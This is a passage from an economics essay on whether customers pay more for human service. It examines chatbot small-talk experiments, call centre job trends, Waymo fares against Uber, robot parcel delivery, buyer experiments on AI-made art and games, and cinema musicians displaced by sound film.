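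Even a signal that works does little to protect jobs. The airline could instead use an upgrade or a lounge pass, which is also expensive. Airlines also have reasons other than signaling to give frequent flyers better service, since their trips are often complicated and they bring in more money. The signal also works only if most customers don't get it. Suppose an airline has 1,000 agents and keeps people only for its top members, who make 15% of the calls. Even if it doubles the time spent on each of those calls, it needs 300 agents.

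### Small talk from a machine

Human support would be harder to sell as a luxury if customers enjoyed talking to a machine just as much. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues ran four online experiments on whether customers like an AI agent that makes small talk. Each had about 400 participants, who imagined contacting a company and then read a scripted chat with its AI representative. In the first three experiments, half the participants read a chat in which the AI discussed the flu season for six turns before asking how it could help, and the other half read one without the small talk.

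| Experiment | Participants analysed | Outcome | With small talk | Without | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 4.91 | 5.79 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 387 | Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.90 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 388 | Points given to the AI, 0 to 10 | 5.40 | 6.03 | −0.21 |

In the third experiment, participants earned ten points, supposedly worth 20 cents each, by taking a quiz that showed them advertisements. They then chose how many points to give the AI representative, believing that this would influence its development. A representative that made small talk received about 13 cents less, and the statistical range for that effect barely excludes zero. The effect was much smaller when people had something to lose than it was in their ratings.

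Participants in the second experiment rated the chatty version as more surprising and more awkward (3.35 against 2.05 on a seven-point scale). A mediation analysis linked the lower satisfaction to both feelings. The method has the same weakness as in the luxury hotel study, because small talk also wastes time and impatience could be mistaken for awkwardness.

The fourth experiment compared small talk about the flu with small talk related to the purchase, such as asking about coffee preferences in a shop that sells coffee machines. Satisfaction was 4.92 with the purchase-related talk and 3.69 with the flu talk. The experiment had no version without small talk, so relevant chat may still be worse than none. The 4.92 is well below the 5.8 or 5.9 that versions without small talk scored earlier, though the scenarios differed.

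None of the experiments included a human agent. In the script, a customer with a late parcel has to listen to warnings about sharing a room with sick people, which would probably be annoying from a person too. Dharmaputri and colleagues cite earlier research in which rapport between customers and human employees had good effects, but their own results are stronger evidence that customers dislike this sort of chatter from a machine than that they would welcome it from a person.

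The ratings of the plain version are less encouraging for support workers. People with a routine question gave nearly 6 out of 7 to a machine that showed no warmth.

### Reversals and the total number of jobs

Call centres have been shrinking while companies such as Klarna took people back. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time that AI chatbots spread.

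The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 106,000, or 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. Offsetting that loss would take more than 2,300 reversals the size of Commonwealth Bank's. *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* (이, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found the clearest slowdown in job growth in AI-exposed industries, such as call centres, in Australia, Germany and the United States.

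The Philippines is the main exception. Its contact centre and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted customer support would be "totally gone". The economist JC Punongbayan, who wrote the Straits Times article, warns that hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry has also cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers, across all outsourced services, to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an over-ambitious target and doesn't by itself show that AI has hurt employment.

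Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose the Philippines had a tenth of the world's call centre jobs, and that its number of jobs grew at the 2025 rate from the end of 2023. Employment elsewhere would then have had to fall by about 7% to produce Revelio's total. The two counts also differ because the Philippine figure includes business process work as well as calls.

AI may have helped move jobs to the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour is easier to trade between countries when software lowers the language barrier. Punongbayan also cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance raised support workers' output by 15%. At that rate, a company needs about 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of queries, though cheaper support could bring in more queries. A company that also moves its calls from Ohio to Manila could add jobs in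 the Philippines while employing fewer agents overall.

Individual companies can also add support staff while the occupation shrinks. *The Human Premium* describes a study by Revelio Labs and the payments company Ramp, which matched AI spending with workforce records at 21,559 American firms. Over two years, customer service staff rose by about 6% at the firms that spent the most on AI per employee, relative to similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Those firms may have taken customers from slower rivals, whose support staff then had less to do. Some may also have replaced outsourced agents with their own, and the comparison would leave out the jobs lost at the outsourcing companies.

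Companies rarely reverse job cuts outright, and it makes the news when they do, while those that shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, as Klarna did, can go unnoticed. Few of the workers who leave get better office jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of call centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

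## Driverless taxis and robot couriers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, charges more than Uber in San Francisco and still attracts plenty of riders. On Chinese university campuses, customers who paid for parcel delivery chose a robot somewhat more often than a human courier. In both cases the human premium looks negative, meaning customers value the service less when a person provides it. The evidence for taxis is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain because driverless cars were scarce and riders also got a nicer car. On the campuses, whether a purchase was embarrassing had only a small effect on the customer's choice between robot and human, and the delivery fee mattered much more.

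### What Waymo charges

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected fares and waiting times for nearly 90,000 rides in San Francisco in spring 2025. For comparable trips, Waymo charged 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft. The gap roughly doubled at peak hours, to about $9.50 over Uber and $11 over Lyft, according to Molla's *As the race for autonomy heats up*.

Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that Obi repeated the comparison with nearly 95,000 rides at the end of 2025. Obi then looked at fares from March to mid-April 2026, which had changed since December by 18% for Waymo, 12% for Lyft, 5% for Uber and 41% for Tesla (Obi, 2026). The last column of the table applies those percentages to the earlier averages. These estimates are rough, partly because Obi had switched from simulated requests to searches by its own users, who may have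 wanted different trips.

| San Francisco, average fare in dollars | Spring 2025 | End of 2025 | Spring 2026 (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 20.43 | 19.69 | about 23.20 |
| Uber | 15.58 | 17.47 | about 18.30 |
| Lyft | 14.44 | 15.47 | about 17.30 |
| Tesla, with a safety driver | | 8.17 | about 11.50 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 12.7% | about 27% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27.3% | about 34% |

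Driverless taxis in San Francisco still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in August 2026, according to *'사람 없는 택시'는 일상* (권지용, 2026), a report for the Korean news site Newsway. The following month, Waymo began giving $2.85 back to riders who took a Waymo after getting off public transport (Dow, 2026, *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back*). For those riders, the discount removes more than half of the spring price gap with Uber.

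### Why the gap narrowed

The price gap between Waymo and Uber shrank by $2.63 during 2025. Uber's price rise accounts for $1.89 of that, and Waymo cut its average fare by only 74 cents, so the narrowing is weak evidence that riders were losing interest in driverless cars.

Waymo's fleet also grew between the two studies, from 800 to more than 1,000 vehicles, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. Suppose 100 people want a ride at the same time. Twenty would pay 6 dollars extra to go without a driver, thirty would pay 2 dollars extra, and fifty would do it only at a discount. With 20 cars, Waymo can charge 6 dollars more than Uber and fill them all. With 50 cars it has to reduce the premium to 2 dollars, and with 100 it has to undercut Uber, even though riders' preferences are the same. The fare gap depends on the least enthusiastic rider Waymo needs to fill its cars, so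 it is a poor measure of what the average customer thinks of drivers.

The price comparison also depends on waiting times and tips. Waymo had the longest waits in spring 2025, and at the end of the year its average wait was still 5.7 minutes, compared with 5.1 for Lyft and 3.2 for Uber. For a rider who values time at 30 dollars an hour, the extra wait costs about 1.30 dollars, which raises Waymo's effective premium over Uber from 2.22 to about 3.50 dollars. Tips reduce the premium, because Waymo riders don't have to tip. An Uber rider who tips 15% pays about 20.10 dollars in total, slightly more than the average Waymo fare.

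Even at its smallest, the gap shows only that enough people would pay more and wait longer to keep about 1,000 driverless cars in business, not that most riders would. Molla reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* that the premium had nearly disappeared on longer trips by the end of 2025.

The premium's return in spring 2026 suggests demand had grown faster than the fleet. In Obi (2026), 63% of people surveyed said they were comfortable with autonomous vehicles, up from 35% in spring 2025, though the later survey covered more places.

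### What riders are paying for

Molla reports that Ashwini Anburajan of Obi attributed the first premium to people's excitement about the technology and to some riders' preference, at times, for riding alone. Without a driver, a rider can make a private phone call, choose the music and skip the small talk. But riders may also be paying for novelty, safety or a better car, and the fare doesn't show how much each adds to the premium.

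The car alone could explain much of the price gap. Waymo's San Francisco fleet has consisted mainly of electric Jaguars, while the cheapest Uber can be any ordinary car in decent condition. A fairer comparison would use Uber's more expensive service with newer, roomier cars. If that service costs 20% more than a basic Uber, it would have cost more than a Waymo at the end of 2025.

Novelty probably matters most to tourists, who are some of Waymo's keenest customers. In Obi's first survey, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber and Lyft. That suggests more than curiosity, but the first people to try a driverless taxi were presumably those who liked the idea. Better evidence would be whether people still pay extra on their twentieth ride, which Waymo must know from its records.

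Waymo estimates that its cars spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million miles, up to June 2026, or about one injury avoided for every 320,000 miles. If a rider would pay 50,000 dollars to avoid an injury, the benefit on a four-mile trip is worth about 60 cents, and some of it goes to pedestrians and people in other cars. Riders may overestimate the danger of human drivers, or worry more about harassment than crashes.

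In Obi's second survey, men trusted robotaxis more than women did. Among men, 57% would trust one to pick up a child and 62% would trust one for getting to hospital in an emergency, compared with 47% and 56% of women. One might expect women to be keener than men if fear of drivers were the main attraction, but these questions are about trust in the machine, and a woman could distrust the software and still dislike riding alone with a stranger.

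Comparing Tesla's San Francisco service with Waymo's is a poor test of how much riders value having the car to themselves. Tesla's cars carry a safety driver and its rides cost half as much, but it was probably subsidising fares to attract customers, who waited about 15 minutes for one of its roughly 156 cars. A much better test will come if California lets Tesla remove the safety drivers. If the company keeps the same cars and fares, any jump in bookings would show how strong that preference is.

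### How many riders, and what happened to drivers

Waymo's paid rides in the United States doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In November the company said only that it was providing more than half a million. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates the actual number at 550,000 to 700,000, because Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,500 cars.

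Most of Waymo's rides are in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

Waymo's market share depends on what counts as the market. A 2025 estimate gave it 27% of San Francisco's ride-hailing, counting only trips that began and ended in areas Waymo served. In August 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that the research company YipitData estimated robotaxis' share of order value at 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. KQED (2025) reported that more people in San Francisco were ordering Waymos than Lyfts. Worldwide, Uber was handling around 230 million trips a week in mid-2025, and Waymo's half a million is about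 0.2% of that.

Regulators still keep some work for human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California took Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Human drivers should pick up some of the longer trips as a result. But that work depends on a safety rule, as the jobs of New Jersey's petrol attendants depend on a law, and drivers may lose it if the software improves.

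The effect on drivers' pay is less clear than the growth in rides. Gridwise (2026), a company that tracks drivers' earnings, found that trips per hour fell by 5.3% in five cities with robotaxis and by 2.6% nationwide. Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta also blames Waymo for lower pay.

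San Francisco, where Waymo is best established, is different. According to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, the median fare there was 16.95 dollars in the second quarters of both 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the platforms' median fee per trip fell from 3.10 to 1.64 dollars, and drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16%. Uber and Lyft may have given up some of their margin to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. Platform fees fell in all five cities and rose in the rest of the country, which fits that explanation, but Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors. The figures also cover only people who are still driving.

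No source gives the number of drivers who have left, but Waymo's ride count sets a rough upper limit on the work drivers have lost to it. If each of its 357,000 rides in California replaced one with a driver, and a driver completes two trips an hour, the lost work comes to about 4,500 full-time weeks. The real loss is smaller, because some riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Many drivers work part-time, so the loss may mean fewer hours for a lot of people.

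A model by University of Maryland researchers suggests that platforms with human drivers are likely to survive (Maryland Smith, 2026). One plausible reason is that Uber's drivers bring their own cars and come out when demand is high, while a robotaxi company has to pay for cars that sit idle when demand is low. But Uber could survive with drivers who work only at busy times, such as Friday nights or when it rains.

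### Robots and couriers on campus

Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, runs parcel stations at Chinese universities. Customers can collect their parcels or pay a small fee to have a robot vehicle or a human courier bring them. *Human or Robot?* covers 32 campuses that offered both kinds of delivery between January and November 2024. Customers collected nearly 97% of the 7.45 million parcels themselves. Robots carried 57% of the 241,517 parcels that the stations delivered, or under 2% of all parcels.

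The 57% doesn't mean that people would prefer robots at the same price. Fees differed between stations, and deliveries with higher fees were less likely to have been made by robots, so robots were probably cheaper on average. At the four stations that changed their fees during the study, the affected service cost between nothing and 2.8 yuan (about 40 cents).

The researchers estimated how the choice of a robot varied with the parcel, the weather and the fee. They used fixed effects, which give each group in the data its own baseline. Baselines for each period keep a general rise in robot use over the year from distorting the results. Baselines for each customer go further by comparing each person's choices only with that person's other choices. The paper's main results use only the period baselines, and a later check adds the customer ones.

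| Change in the chance of choosing a robot, in percentage points | Period baselines | Period and customer baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing purchase | +11.5 | +2.3 |
| Bad weather | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| One yuan more in the fee | −14.9 | −9.9 |

Embarrassing purchases here are sex toys, condoms and lingerie. Suppose one student always chooses the robot and orders both condoms and textbooks, while another always chooses the courier and orders only textbooks. The first method would attribute the difference between the two students to the condoms, although neither student ever changed their choice. The second method would find no effect. The drop from 11.5 to 2.3 points therefore suggests that most of the original effect comes from differences between students who buy these things and students who don't. The remaining effect is worth about a quarter of a yuan in fees, or three or four US cents.

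The study doesn't measure embarrassment directly either, but it cites supporting work by Holthöwer and Van Doorn, who found that people felt less judged by a robot when buying something like medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. A robot's lack of social standing, which seems to put off guests in luxury hotels, is an advantage here.

The weather effect nearly disappears in the second column. The researchers say customer baselines remove the variation needed to measure it. But the weather still changes from day to day at each station, and differs between stations on the same day. It seems more likely that campuses with worse weather used fewer robots for other reasons.

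Habit looks far stronger. Compared with first-time customers, those who had last chosen a robot were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose one again, and those who had last chosen a courier were about 50 points less likely to choose a robot. But these estimates don't account for each customer's baseline preference, so they mix habit with lasting differences between people. For example, a student who lives beside the robot's stop might choose it every time simply because it is convenient.

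The fee changes suggest that many customers weren't very attached to either option. When one station cut the courier's fee from 2 yuan to 1, the robots' share of deliveries fell by 27 points. When another dropped its 1-yuan courier fee, their share fell by 20 points. Raising the robot's fee from 1.5 to 2.5 yuan at a third station cut its share by 15 points, while a rise from 2.2 to 2.8 yuan at a fourth had little effect. Each result comes from one campus, but 15 cents was enough to outweigh any reluctance many customers had about dealing with a courier.

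### When a person makes a service worth less

A human presence has negative value when the customer loses more in privacy, effort or risk than they gain in help and company. This is most likely when the contact is long and hard to escape, as in the back of a car. A customer can walk away from a barista who talks too much, but a passenger may have another twenty minutes to go. It is also likely when the purchase reveals something the customer would rather hide, or when the customer wants only the result. Someone waiting for a parcel gains little from meeting the courier.

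The machine also has to cope when something goes wrong. People who would hesitate to send a robotaxi for a child want an adult there in case of trouble, and they may accept an awkward conversation in return. So the same customer can value a human driver more on one trip than on another.

Under the keep-or-replace rule, a driver whose presence lowers the fare has to cost less than the machine. At the end of 2025, Waymo's fare was 2.22 dollars higher than Uber's, a difference of 4.44 dollars an hour at two trips an hour. If the whole gap had been due to the driver, Uber's driver and car together would have had to cost 4.44 dollars an hour less than Waymo's driverless car to be equally profitable.

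Waymo still needs people to clean and charge its cars and to help remotely when one gets stuck. Passengers who want to be alone have no reason to object to these workers, because they don't meet them. In taxis, unlike in hotels, the job that involves meeting customers is therefore the first to disappear.

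## Experiments on whether buyers pay for human involvement

Experiments can measure a human premium more cleanly than Waymo's fares can, because researchers can change only what people are told about who made a product. Most have used products such as art prints, stories and computer games, and their results conflict. People tend to rate a work lower when they believe AI made it, but the difference often shrinks or disappears when they have to spend money. Few of these experiments could detect a premium of about 5%, though, which would be enough to pay for the worker in the café example at the start.

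### Wanting what others can't have

Imas's case for the relational sector rests partly on the idea that people value something more when others want it and can't have it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, expressed this as an addition to what a buyer gets from the product itself:

value to the buyer = v + α × (w − v)

Here v is what the product alone is worth to the buyer, w is what it is worth to the person who wants it most but can't get it, and α is how much the buyer enjoys the difference between the two. If α is 0.5, someone who would normally pay $10 for a T-shirt would pay $13 if someone who valued it at $16 missed out. If nobody who missed out values it more than the buyer does, the buyer would pay nothing extra.

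In one experiment, researchers asked people for the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the study. In one group, the experimenter announced that some people, picked at random, would lose the chance to buy. Those who kept the chance offered nearly 50% more than people in the other group. This experiment had 95 participants, and an auction of the same shirt had 274, according to Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies*. In the auction, when four bidders knew that two others had been excluded, they bid nearly 60% more on average than bidders in a group of six where everyone could bid. The increase disappeared when bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the shirt less than they did, so scarcity alone can't explain it.

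In another experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for an art print in two situations. The median was 50% higher when only 60 of them, chosen at random, would be able to buy. Imas later wrote that willingness to pay had roughly doubled in these experiments, but the published paper reports increases of about 50%.

Neither the T-shirt nor the print experiment tests whether people prefer a human maker to a machine. Raising prices by excluding buyers is also bad for jobs. Suppose a print costs 2 dollars to make and half of 100 people would pay 4 dollars for it, so the seller makes a profit of 100 dollars from 50 sales. If the seller shuts out 40 people and half of the remaining 60 will now pay 6 dollars, its profit rises to 120 dollars, but it sells only 30 prints, 40% fewer than before. A restaurant that is hard to get into can charge more in the same way, but it needs only enough waiters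 for the tables it fills.

Imas extended this research to AI in newer work with Graelin Mandel. People bid for physical art prints described as having different amounts of AI involvement. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if AI had. Imas concludes that people see AI work as easy to reproduce, even when the seller says few copies exist.

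The two percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to the value of each kind of print, not how much more people pay for human work. If both kinds were worth 10 dollars in large editions, the only copy of a human-made print would be worth 14.40 dollars and the only copy of an AI-made one 12.10 dollars, a human premium of 19%. The actual premium also depends on whether people pay more for human work in large editions, which the percentages don't measure. Imas's essay gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell how precise the estimates are.

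### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested for a human premium in something people buy to use. Their 1,025 American participants designed simple computer games, bought them, or both. Each human designer started from a basic game, such as one resembling Tetris, and directed an AI coding agent through three rounds of changes, testing the game after each. When AI designed a game alone, it had one attempt and couldn't test the result. The human designers included 180 people with creative jobs, such as game developers and graphic designers.

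Buyers tried each game and then named the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A computer drew a price between zero and one dollar, and the buyer paid it only if it was below their limit. This gave buyers a reason to name their true limit, because a lower one could make them miss a price they would have accepted, and a higher one could make them pay more than the game was worth to them.

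In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Professionals also did worse than the AI, though by less than amateurs did. Both groups had expected buyers to pay more for their own games than for the AI's, amateurs by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents. In a separate study, buyers rated the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished.

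To look for a human premium, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers, but not others, whether a human or an AI had designed each game. If people value human involvement for its own sake, the AI's lead should shrink when they know. The lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers who weren't told couldn't guess the designer, putting the chance that it was human at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. Buyers who were told remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games, so they hadn't simply overlooked the label. Some of them also knew that the human designer would receive the amount they offered, but this made no difference.

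The label didn't reverse buyers' preference for the AI's games, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it had some value. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents, so a human designer's name could have been worth anything from minus 5 to plus 7 cents. Seven cents is nearly a fifth of the average price of a human-designed game, and the café needed a premium of under 5%.

The human designers also used AI to write their code. According to Imas, any AI involvement makes a work seem less exclusive. If so, these games may have lost most of their human premium. The experiment compared games with some human involvement to games with none, so a wholly human-made game might have done better.

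### Auctions of art and poetry

A human premium is more likely to appear in art auctions. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned a laboratory auction with 240 people and chose human and AI pictures that people couldn't tell apart. They titled the resulting paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. With only 60 people in each version of the experiment, they could reliably detect a difference in average bids of about £1.20 or more, so they could have missed a smaller premium.

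Timo Heinrich then joined them for a larger experiment, described in a plan also called *Valuing AI Art* (2026). They planned to recruit 1,068 British adults online to bid for either art prints or mugs with a haiku printed on them. Some bidders would learn that a human had made the picture or poem, and others that AI had. Each person would have 12 pounds to spend and bid in ten auctions against three others. The highest bidder would win but pay only the second-highest bid, so, as in the games market, nobody would gain by misstating what an item was worth to them.

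Hamburg University of Technology (2026) announced *A Silver Lining?*, a working paper on two kinds of product, on 23 July, but did not give the results. Despite the earlier indifference, the researchers predicted lower bids for AI work in both cases. The haikus make this a useful test because a mug holds coffee equally well whoever wrote the poem. The planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence, which is nearly 12% of the value of a 5-pound mug and more than twice the premium the café needed.

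### What people say and what they pay

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, what they choose when they have to give something up. The strongest evidence that people disfavor AI work comes from what they say. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to an abstract reprinted by National Affairs. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews similar results for paintings, music and news headlines. The usual explanations it lists are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a maker, and the feelings and intentions they attribute to a human mind.

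*Would you read a story written by a machine?* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) measured both people's stated preferences and their actual choices. Participants read the first part of a story written by AI, but only half were told that AI wrote it. All were then asked how much money or time they would give up to read the rest. Those who knew about the AI rated the story lower but gave up as much to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. A café owner's survey would probably also overstate how much customers' spending depends on having human staff.

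The effect of the label doesn't always disappear when buyers spend real money, and music may be an exception. ProMarket (2026) describes research in which listeners preferred AI songs until they learned that AI had composed them, and then also became less willing to pay. Disclosure matters most where buyers would otherwise not know, as with songs on a streaming service, and less in restaurants, where guests can see who serves them.

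Studies of art and advertising also differ on whether people reward human work or penalise AI work. Columbia Business School reports research in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less in one exercise. Human-made art gained value only when people saw it beside AI-labelled work. MIT Sloan reports that when Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline studied persuasive writing such as advertisements, knowing the source raised people's ratings of human work but didn't lower their ratings of AI work. If the Columbia result applies to cafés, a human barista would be worth more to an owner whose competitors had all installed machines, but little extra where every café has a barista.

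Differences in quality can also hide a human premium or be mistaken for one. Fortune (2026) reports that apps built with AI were less popular with users than others. A researcher it interviewed said that inexperienced people using AI may build worse apps, or that users may want something with human value added. Popularity alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Goldberg and Lam of an online image marketplace, where allowing AI images raised sales and displaced human creators. Buyers were spending real money, but they also had more images to choose from, so some may have liked human work as much as before and still found something better suited to their purpose.

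These differences explain much of the conflict. Collectors buy a one-off picture partly for its origin, while people who buy a game or a stock photograph mainly need it to serve its purpose. People can also express a principle in a rating without spending any money. I expect buyers to pay the largest premium for human work when they care who made the thing and can't easily get a better one from a machine. Experiments on luxury hotels and robots are consistent with this, since robots were at a greater disadvantage where guests were buying status.

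### Which jobs people would hand to an AI

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about tasks instead of products in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to let an AI agent handle travel and communication than their health, mental health or professional work. They were also more willing when they trusted the agent or expected to save money.

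Privacy worries differed a lot between the areas, but they didn't predict willingness to automate once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors. Many people wanted the AI to do most of a task and a human to have the final say.

The human involvement that respondents wanted was often their own. People who feared that automation would take away their own fulfilment were less keen on it, but someone who prefers to write their own letters creates no work for a secretary. The scenarios also covered tasks such as booking a trip, not being served on one. A traveller might happily let software choose the hotel and still want a person at the desk, or the other way round. Respondents also didn't have to pay for the options they preferred.

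### From a print to a waiter

Imas reasons that the argument about art extends to hospitality, teaching and care, but does not test this in an experiment on services. There are reasons to doubt that results for objects apply directly to services.

Telling buyers who made a print doesn't change the print, but a waiter changes the meal itself. A waiter may notice that a diner is cold or make a couple laugh, but may also hover or forget the wine. Experiments with labels can't measure these effects, so they could miss a large premium for good service, and they would also miss the drawbacks of unwanted company.

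Buyers in the games market also never met the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between a maker and a buyer might create a preference that a label doesn't. The games market may therefore be a better guide to a motorway hotel, where a guest staying one night usually doesn't know the receptionist, than to a neighbourhood café, where regulars know the barista.

Exclusivity also works differently in hospitality. A waiter's time can't be copied, so guests know without a certificate that nobody else is getting the same attention at that moment. But most customers of an ordinary café can get that attention by joining the queue, and nobody envies them for it. The 44% gain for a one-off print is therefore more relevant to a chef's table with eight seats than to most hospitality jobs.

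### An experiment for a café or hotel

The campus parcel stations came fairly close to a clean test of human service, but only four of them changed their fees. A café chain could run a better test by randomly assigning its shops to three arrangements with the same menu, prices and equipment.

| Arrangement | Extra worker | What customers see |
|---|---|---|
| Kiosk only | None | A screen and a shelf of finished drinks |
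| Hidden worker | One, helping behind a wall | The same screen and shelf |
| Visible worker | One, doing the same tasks at the counter | A person who greets them and hands over the drink |

The difference in sales between kiosk-only and hidden-worker shops would measure the value of the extra labor. The difference between hidden-worker and visible-worker shops would measure the human premium, as long as waiting times were similar. Starbucks' figures combine the two effects. Conversation takes time, so the chain would have to record waits and perhaps give the visible worker slightly fewer tasks.

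The experiment should last at least six months, since some people will try a kiosk out of curiosity and others need time to find another café. If six-month sales growth has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across shops, the chain would need about 40 shops in each of the three groups, or 120 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% human premium. If Starbucks had picked its 3,000 pilot shops by lottery, the same calculation suggests it could have detected an effect on sales of about half a percentage point.

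Based on the earlier café's figures, the extra worker would have to bring in about 3.6 more customers an hour, or 9% more, to cover a wage of 20 dollars.

A hotel could run a cheaper test on its own booking page by offering check-in with a person as an option, randomly varying the price shown to each visitor, and counting how many pay. Suppose the hotel has 105 occupied rooms and guests stay two nights on average, so about 52 parties arrive each day. A receptionist for 16 hours at 30 dollars an hour costs 480 dollars. If half of the arriving parties chose the option, each would have to pay about 18 dollars to cover that. If only a tenth did, each would have to pay more than 90 dollars, or the hotel would have to recover some of the cost from the other guests.

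## Musicians after recorded sound

Machines have been able to replace live background music for more than a century, long enough to see what happened to the musicians. Sound film removed most musicians from American theatres within a few years, and an expensive union campaign failed to bring them back. Live music survived elsewhere, and Ozimek counts more American musicians today than at any time since 1850. But the population has also more than quadrupled since 1900, and the lost jobs were among the best in the trade.

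### Machines that play music

Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. It played music from a roll of punched paper, and air passing through the holes moved levers that pressed the keys. A person only had to pump the pedals. Thomas Edison had invented the phonograph in 1877, and a commercial version also appeared in 1895, according to Ozimek's EIG essay.

In the Economic Innovation Group interview *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), Ozimek observes that bars and hotels still hire pianists, while hardly anyone uses a player piano. He suggests that listeners like to watch a person play and not know what is coming next. That may be why some hotels pay for a pianist, but the player piano declined because records and radio could supply a whole orchestra without a piano in the room. They replaced many pianists for the same reason.

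Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the American musicians' union, judges that early records created more work for musicians than they eliminated, because they led more people to enjoy music. Later, more than half a million jukeboxes went into cafés and bars. Leiter infers that these eliminated only hundreds of musicians' jobs, because many of the machines were in small places that had not employed a band.

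### The rise and fall of the cinema orchestra

Silent film had created most of the jobs that sound film removed. Joseph Weber, who led the American Federation of Musicians, recalled in *President Weber's Annual Report* (1931) that the first exhibitors tried showing films without music, but the result lacked the glamour people expected of a theatre. Audiences wanted music, and only musicians could provide it well in a silent cinema. Leiter credits films with a tenfold increase in theatre musicians, to 22,000 in 1926.

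These were unusually good jobs. About 60,000 of the union's 140,000 members made their living from music alone, according to Weber, and a third of those worked in theatres until 1928. Many of the other members were competent players who had moved into another occupation.

In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film. In 1927 Fox demonstrated a system that recorded sound on the film itself, and *The Jazz Singer* came out. Leiter puts the cost of a 15-player orchestra, paid $60 a week each, at $46,800 a year, excluding the conductor. Sound equipment for a cinema with about 3,000 seats cost at most $15,000, so a cinema that replaced its orchestra could recover that cost in under four months, before running costs.

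The keep-or-replace rule can be used to estimate how much extra revenue an orchestra would have had to bring in. If a large cinema sold 30,000 tickets a week at 30 cents, its players cost 3 cents a ticket, or 10% of the price. Once films came with their own music, audiences would have had to pay about 3 cents more per ticket to hear it played live.

Saving on wages is a weaker explanation for why small cinemas installed sound equipment. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a film history, describes a pianist in a small theatre who had earned about $40 a week. Equipment for a cinema with around 1,000 seats cost $9,000, more than four years of one such pianist's wages. Owners of these cinemas more likely installed it because their customers wanted films that talked. The pianist then lost the job because the new films included music.

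Leiter gives these figures for musicians in American theatres of all kinds:

| Year | Theatre musicians |
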